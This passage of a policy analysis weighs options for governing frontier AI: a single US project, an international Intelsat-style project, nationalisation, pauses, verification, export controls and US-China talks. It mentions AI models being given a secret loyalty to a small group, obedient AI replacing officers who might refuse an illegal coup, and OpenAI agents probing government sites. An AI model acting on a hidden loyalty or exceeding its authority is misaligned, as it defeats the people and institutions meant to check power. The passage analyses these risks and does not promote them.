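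Pooling all the chips in one project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Suppose it lengthened the lead from seven months to ten. The project would then have more time to pause if a test went badly. But if China responded with its own project and gained four months, the lead would shrink to six, less than before. A government that had justified the project by the need to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause.

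Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence, like nuclear weapons, should be under public authority and not a chief executive's control. He notes that the special governance arrangements of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them, while constitutions and courts have lasted for centuries. This is a strong argument for public control over military uses and the most dangerous training runs, but it doesn't show that the state must employ the researchers. Private companies run nuclear reactors under public licence, for example.

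Aschenbrenner argues that the state should run frontier AI development, not just regulate it, because regulation would be too slow. He fears that during an intelligence explosion the situation would change every week, so a regulator that needs years to write standards would be useless. Somebody would have to make decisions on ambiguous evidence, as in a war. He admits he isn't confident that a government project would do this well, only that start-ups would do it worse.

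His conclusion therefore depends on how strong research feedback turns out to be. The case for a single project is reasonable if a year's progress takes weeks, but much weaker if progress takes years, because regulators then have time to learn. Estimates of feedback don't show which is more likely, and a government that waits to find out may have no time left to set up the project.

### What one project does to checks on power

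Forethought considers it very unclear whether centralising AI development in a single project would be good or bad, but tentatively guesses that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. Now, if one developer biased its models towards its own interests, experts at rival companies could find out and would have good reason to make it public. A single project would have no Western rivals. It would be under less pressure to sell its best models, so it could keep them for itself, and it would work more closely with the president than several companies could.

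Forethought argues that all of this makes a coup easier. A small group with sole access to the best AI could give it a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve that group. Few outsiders would have the expertise to detect it.

Aschenbrenner sees a similar danger in private development, where he thinks a chief executive might become able to overthrow the government. He trusts the state more because of its traditional checks, including generals who refuse illegal orders. But that check works only while people carry out the orders. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 20 officers, each with a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If obedient AI systems replace 15 of them, the chance rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

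Real officers influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but replacing them with obedient machines would weaken the check under almost any assumptions. AI from a private company could weaken it too, but a state project adds the risk that one person commands both the AI and the army from the start.

Forethought suggests several safeguards. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. The law could also bar the project from making money, investing in media companies or lobbying politicians.

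Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether centralisation is wise but proposes seven safety features in case it happens. One is a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject the training of each new model. Another is a set of rules that would let both technical staff and leaders trigger a pause in the work. Staff could object formally and anonymously through a representative, and the project would have to resolve the objection. Urgent warnings would go through a channel modelled on CRITIC, an American system for critical intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

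The other features are:

- internal audits, with a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe;
- a division that follows rivals' progress and plans for crises, including attempts to seize power from inside;
- research into ways of verifying international agreements;
- limits on what automated researchers may do.

These measures would help an honest leadership notice danger in time, but they would do less against a dishonest one. A government can change its own rules, whereas companies are forced to compete. Forethought has seen no plan that comes close to adequately explaining what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power.

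### Sharing the project with other states

If several governments shared the project, no single leader would command it. Belfield proposes a public-private partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies, which countries would join partly to get scarce AI chips. It would start with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, and later absorb the remaining frontier projects and seek agreements with adversaries. Members could easily abandon the pilot, but they could not easily restore competitors once the partnership had absorbed them.

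The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a more detailed plan in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. He bases it on Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation that began in 1964 and ran communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. Taiwan could invest but would not be a founder.

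The project would hire one or more companies to do the work. Members would forbid anyone else from using more than 10^27 operations to train a model without the project's approval. This limit is ten times the American state threshold. To get approval, a developer would have to accept checks that its model could not meaningfully automate AI research.

Under the draft treaty, votes depend on shares:

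| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies, which get no votes | 23% |

The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, need two-thirds of the votes, and the nine founders together would have barely enough, at 67%. According to MacAskill's summary, two-thirds of the founders must also agree, so any four of them could block a major decision that an American president wanted.

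But the draft treaty leaves out the founders' rule and doesn't specify what happens to the votes on shares that companies buy. If companies bought the whole 23% and those votes disappeared, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and could make major decisions alone. A treaty based on this plan would have to prevent this.

MacAskill also proposes physical checks. Half of the project's computing would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could use kill switches in the data centres. He doubts that the US government would accept this and offers a milder version in which each founding country could destroy only its own chips.

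The project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders. One method, Shamir's secret sharing, hides a key on a curve and gives each member a different point on it. If any two members should be able to recover the key, the curve is a straight line, and the key is where it crosses the vertical axis. One point alone fits any key, but two points determine the line and therefore the key. A more complicated curve can require five members, or all nine. This protects the stored weights, but the project has to decrypt them to run the model, so the people who operate the chips would need monitoring too.

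The United States would give up some control in return for foreign money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. MacAskill also lists threats other countries could make, such as refusing to sell the machines that print chips. He concedes that many of these threats seem unlikely now but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes its research as closer to work in progress, and MacAskill has become more hesitant since he wrote the plan. He now thinks it more likely that the intelligence explosion will be muted and that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI do what people want. Slower progress would therefore weaken the case for both a shared project and Aschenbrenner's national one.

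### How rival states might respond

States outside the project might try to stop it. Forethought suggests that China could respond to a single American project by trying harder to steal the model or by blockading Taiwan. MacAskill imagines some countries threatening cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war. Frightened rivals would also have an obvious target if the project were centralised.

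MacAskill's answer is to offer outside countries that keep to the rules a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The money might be enough to persuade a small country, but China would have to trust a promise from a project in which the United States had most of the votes and only the founders had kill switches.

Suspicion between the US and China is already high without any such project. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts take the presence of Anthropic engineers at the NSA, and the company's clash with the Pentagon, as proof that the US government won't let private companies' values limit its use of AI. Many American analysts consider Chinese developers effectively nationalised. An openly national project in either country would confirm the other's suspicions.

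### Could Washington take over a frontier developer?

Buying both OpenAI and Anthropic would cost about $3.15 trillion at recent valuations, but far less after the kind of crash Schneier and Sanders have in mind. The government would also have to honour, renegotiate or cancel computing commitments of about $1.6 trillion.

Ackerman wants to pay nothing, but the Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. The president probably couldn't act alone either. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman took over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. Ackerman suggests using the Defense Production Act, but its priority orders direct what a company produces and don't transfer ownership.

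Buying the company wouldn't secure the people who make it valuable. jhallard argues that much of a frontier developer's knowledge is tacit and can't be seized, because it exists in researchers' judgement and habits of working together. Many leading researchers are already rich, and California's lack of non-compete agreements lets them move to a rival at will. A top researcher may earn 50 times as much as a merely good one, a gap that civil-service pay wouldn't allow.

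jhallard imagines the government forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it refuses fewer requests. The engineers obey but stop working late, and the job takes twice as long as usual. A few essential researchers leave, investors lose confidence, and the government has to guarantee the company's commitments in return for seats on the board. The government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

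Investors may be harder to frighten than jhallard expected, since Anthropic's share sale succeeded despite its fight with the Pentagon. But Anthropic kept its managers throughout that dispute, whereas a state takeover would replace them, and OpenAI's staff nearly walked out over a change of management in 2023.

Slower work would be a serious disadvantage because models become obsolete so fast. Suppose the length of task that rivals' models can handle doubles every four months, while a seized developer's takes eight months to double. From the same starting point, the rivals' models could handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as the seized developer's after a year. A centralised project would have no domestic rivals, but at half its former pace it would lose a seven-month lead over China in 14 months.

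Researchers may not keep this leverage, though. As developers automate their research, jhallard expects power to move from the staff to a small group of executives. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but a government could wait until the company depends on 15 executives and is more like an ordinary defence contractor.

Waiting until developers are more automated would make a takeover easier but also more dangerous, because fewer people could stop the work by refusing to do it. Today, researchers could ruin a takeover by leaving, and they could also refuse to train a model with a secret loyalty. Nationalising a highly automated developer would therefore require much stronger outside checks than a takeover now.

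The Cairo Review lists four triggers that could make a state takeover more likely: a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, a major advance that officials discover too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence.

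### What the Chinese state does

Supporters of an American project often assume that China has one already or could create one overnight. The account in The Cairo Review, of a state that steers private developers instead of owning them, differs from three common assumptions:

| Common assumption | The Cairo Review's account |
|---|---|
| The state runs the leading developers | They are private or partly private, while state-owned companies are expanding computing capacity |
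| Beijing would seize a developer once AI mattered enough | It would probably try tighter licences, compulsory access and control of computing first |
| The developers are part of the military | There is no evidence of deep involvement, whereas American agencies use American models for defence and intelligence |

The evidence for the last row is the weakest, because a secret military programme might leave few public traces. The other two fit China's published policy better. A 2025 law reaffirmed private companies' importance to the economy, and official documents stress researchers' pay and their freedom to move between companies and institutes. The current five-year plan relies on buying and leasing computing power, evaluating models and monitoring their risks throughout their use.

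Steering is also risky. Even without a formal takeover, official demands could gradually build up and do the damage that jhallard fears in America.

Beijing might still take harder measures if a developer became indispensable and resisted guidance, or if a military crisis broke out over Taiwan. According to the Cairo Review, the most important trigger may be evidence that American or allied developers had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private companies whose interests differed from the state's. A successful American project could therefore lead China to start a state project, which supporters of the American one assume it already has.

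## Slowing, pausing or prohibiting frontier development

Oversight, partnership and state-run development usually leave frontier AI advancing about as fast as its developers can manage. Restriction makes it advance more slowly or stop. Public debate often calls every such proposal a "pause", but the proposals differ in how they end:

| Proposal | What happens | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Slower pace | Development continues, but below the speed developers could reach | When the rule changes |
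| Temporary pause | Some activity stops | On a date set beforehand |
| Conditional halt | Some activity stops, at once or after a failed test | When a stated condition is met |
| Prohibition | Some activity becomes illegal | No planned end |

### What to restrict and how to check it

Each of the four can apply to computing power, training runs, research or release. Limits on release are the easiest to check but restrict the least, because a company can keep using an unreleased model to build the next one.

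| What the rule restricts | How inspectors could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Chip makers' sales records, site visits, electricity use | Hidden chips |
| Training runs | Reports from developers, monitoring inside data centres | Training spread over many small sites |
| AI research, including automated research | Interviews, whistleblowers, records of experiments | Small experiments and unwritten ideas |
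| Release | Looking at what is on sale | Everything a company does internally |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a limit on the size of training runs could slow or stop AI development, depending on how low governments set it. But *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving models under a fixed limit, even one lower than developers commonly use now. If software efficiency keeps tripling each year, governments would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year to keep models from improving.

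Strict proposals therefore restrict research too, which is much harder to inspect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) assumes that developers could still serve their existing models to customers during a halt. Inspectors would have to distinguish permitted customer use from banned experiments, possibly on the same chips. Their task would be easier because researchers need computing power to test ideas and few people can advance the frontier. If a company automated its research with AI agents, the agents would need chips, which leave traces, but the company would employ fewer people who might report a violation.

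Another approach gives each member state a key to the others' AI infrastructure, so any of them could stop development by withholding its key. That makes a halt easy to enforce, but a government would have to let a rival switch off its data centres.

### Who wants a restriction, and which kind

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence, which Hinton and Bengio signed. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The prohibition could therefore be lifted, though the conditions are demanding. The statement sets no computing limit and gives no way to recognise a project that is about to produce superintelligence.

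Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence aims compatible with human survival, so any group that builds one with present methods, even a well-intentioned one, will kill everyone. They want a treaty that places powerful chips under international monitoring and bans research into more efficient AI, with states willing to use force against data centres that violate it. If they are right, no country can win the race to superintelligence, so stopping is in every government's own interest.

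*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) turns a similar position into a draft treaty. Members would restrict frontier research and use export controls, diplomacy and sanctions on states that did not join. Conditions for lifting the restrictions might include years of success in alignment (making AI pursue the aims people intend) and a single, globally monitored development project. The full treaty would follow stages of confidence-building and transparency.

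Employees of the frontier developers asked for less in their open letter of 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, counts 1,224 signatories and says that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The signatories ask for the ability to slow down if it ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), so someone who opposes any slowdown today could sign the letter.

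Dario Amodei wants to slow down now. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, but that "progress will still seem fast". He cites AI's growing part in AI research and the July attack on Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the access an employee would have.
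2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

A company can take only the first step on its own. In a second essay in November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. thezvi explains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei means them as a minimum and opposes a broad federal override of state law.

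OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported in September in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Such rules could be limited to oversight, without slowing development. Altman also said on a podcast in July that companies may have to slow development so that society has time to "harden" against new abilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

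President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal. He holds that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI is his term for AI). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gives a fuller argument, reported in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026). He says Chinese models are responsible for the AI-based attacks on the United States, and that the best defence is for American developers to stay at the frontier. Better models do help defenders find flaws, but hospitals and power companies could still use existing models during a slowdown in building new ones. Bessent also leaves out attacks by OpenAI's own agents.

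The November summit with Xi Jinping softened Trump's tone. Trump told a reporter that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and says this can't wait until 2027.

### How much delay a lead allows

Suppose developer A is six months ahead of C, its closest Chinese competitor, and four months ahead of B, an American rival. B would then need four months at its usual speed to match A's current model.

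| Who slows down | Lead gone after a complete stop | Lead gone at half speed | Delay to the next advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 4 months, to B | 8 months, to B | 4 months |
| A and B | 6 months, to C | 12 months, to C | 6 months |
| A, B and C | Never, if all comply | Never, if all comply | As long as all comply |

The delay is the same whether A stops or slows. At half speed, A stays ahead of B for eight months but makes only four months' progress, so it ends up four months behind its original schedule. Slowing spreads the delay over a longer period, which may suit staff and customers better.

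An agreement between A and B adds only two months of delay, and B has a reason to refuse it, because under a complete stop C would overtake B after two months. B might accept a cap at A's current level instead, because it could keep working until it caught up with A. The delay would still be six months, but A would give up its lead over B.

The table assumes that followers keep their usual speed when the leader stops. Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that they would slow down, because part of their progress comes from learning from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. Suppose half of B's speed comes from its own research and half from copying A, and the copying falls in proportion to the gap. B then needs about five and a half months to catch up, and C needs a little over eight.

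Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk. But Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, or just under ten months after adjusting for copying. American companies therefore can't take even one extra year without losing their lead, unless they find a way to bind or slow China.

### What the time would have to achieve

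If AI turns out to be as useful as Amodei expects, delaying it would also lead to deaths it could have prevented. He believes it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he says his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to six million more deaths. The delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe killing all eight billion people by more than 0.075 percentage points.

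That bar is easy to meet for anyone who puts the risk at several per cent and expects researchers to make progress in the extra year. It can't be met if the year changes nothing, since a pause that leaves safety teams the same size, hospitals unrepaired and regulators without staff only delays the danger. The bar is also too high in one respect, because doctors and biologists could keep using existing models during the pause.

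### When a rival may be cheating

A joint halt that includes China removes the limit in the table only if each side can detect a secret project in time to respond. In Gan's model, cooperation can last as long as each country gains at least as much from the agreement as it has to spend on monitoring to deter cheating.

Detecting a secret project in time to stop it becomes harder as computing grows. Suppose a project needs 12 months to reach the frozen frontier and inspectors need four months to find it, which leaves eight months to respond. If the computing available to the project grows 3.3 times in a year, as the world's supply recently has, the same work started a year later takes less than four months and could be finished before inspectors find it. In one of Gan's examples, the agreement holds for just under 19 months.

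The exact month depends on the example's assumptions, but during any long halt governments would have to either limit the growth of computing too or keep improving their inspections. A six-month pause avoids most of this problem.

### The companies' own pauses in 2026

Frontier developers stopped some of their work several times in 2026 without being legally ordered to. Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for customers, and a longer hold on its largest planned run, which it lifted on 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

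In late September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after another incident and promised to resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. By 17 November, less than eight weeks later, GPT-6.2 Astra was second in Artificial Analysis' ranking.

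So the companies can stop quickly and will accept some commercial cost. But these pauses followed failures, lasted only weeks, and ended when the company chose to end them. No outsider could have prolonged them. They strongly suggest that a developer will stop to repair a specific fault, but give little reason to think it would give up a four-month lead to let the rest of society prepare.

Anthropic's policy supports the more pessimistic reading. In February 2026 the company dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Its restraint therefore depends on how far behind its competitors are, and a binding rule would change that.

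Elon Musk, who backed Amodei's essay, expects research to continue regardless. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports his view that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would not stop a developer from using its unreleased models to pull far ahead.

### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

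American competition law is an obstacle to Amodei's second step. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a deal between competitors to limit output as one of the worst kinds. An agreement among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to delay their next models would look much like such a deal, because customers would have worse products for longer while the companies saved billions of dollars on training.

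Good motives might not protect companies that agree to pause AI development from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. No court seems to have applied this reasoning to an AI pause, but a company's lawyers would have to take it seriously. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

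The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to. An agreement to use common methods for testing models is fairly easy to defend, since companies in many industries write technical standards together, but an agreement to limit how fast each company improves its product is much harder to defend. Companies are free to lobby together for a law that would slow them all, even where a private agreement to do so would be illegal.

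Congress could pass such a law or grant an exemption. The Defense Production Act already protects certain voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises, and federal officials used that provision during the pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. The provision might cover an AI agreement if the president judged it necessary for national defence, but the current president thinks national defence requires faster AI development.

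### Do calls for restriction serve the leaders?

In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear in order to capture its regulators. Karpf (2026) raises a related objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, although he opposes unregulated AI and agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial incentives make the dangers worse. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow the race, and he doubts that the industry should police itself.

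The charge fits some restrictions much better than others. In the example, A benefits if both companies stop completely, because A keeps its lead over B, goes on selling the best model and spends less on training. If development is instead capped at the current frontier, B can catch up and A loses its lead. A rule that forbids new companies from training large models protects every established developer. The terms a company supports are therefore better evidence of its interests than its general enthusiasm for caution. Embedded evaluators, for instance, are awkward for Anthropic and give it no obvious protection from competitors.

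Opponents have interests too. A complete stop would keep a company that is behind from catching up. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company was trying to regain its place among the leaders, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Chip designers also earn more when training runs grow.

thezvi makes a criticism that doesn't depend on motive. Anthropic tries to stay at the frontier so that others will copy its good practices, but this also makes others race harder. If its standards are too low for superintelligence, as he believes, the example isn't worth the extra speed.

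### Chip export controls

The United States already restricts frontier development in China. Since 2022 it has required licences to export advanced AI chips and the equipment that makes them. The most advanced chip Chinese buyers can obtain under licence is Nvidia's H200, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power.

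These controls slow the follower, which gives the leader room to slow down too. In the example, if they cut C's speed by a fifth, C needs seven and a half months to reach A instead of six. They would have to halve C's speed to give A and B a full year. Amodei supports tighter controls for this reason, along with better protection against model theft.

But controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Trump acknowledged this on 20 November, saying he wanted to sell China only "older chips" but that it would make them itself if the United States sold none (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Bessent says China has ordered few H200s while it builds up its own production, and that it is probably many years behind. If China succeeds, the controls will lose their effect, and foreign inspectors will find it harder to count the chips that any future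 treaty depends on.

They also make such a treaty harder to negotiate. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. A Chinese official can reasonably ask why China should trust a proposal for joint restraint that begins by restraining China. The American answer is that nobody in Washington would agree to slow down without a secure lead, and both points can be true.

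### The US–China dialogue

When Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026, their governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, neither of which mentions a limit on development. The texts are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

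Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that before the channel can work, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. The United States still has no such federal requirement. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

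Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent instead announced that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that this agreement appeared in no written statement. The Chinese account says only that AI should remain under human control and names no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

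Trump also promised "joint guardrails" but gave no details. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that by the end of November neither government had explained how anyone would check compliance with the military understanding. By early December, neither had announced any limit on computing, training or release. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

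This is far less than a pause, but it resembles the first stage of the draft treaty on superintelligence, which also starts with transparency and confidence-building. An incident channel would also be useful during a halt, because a government that detected an unexplained training run could ask about it before deciding that the other side had cheated.
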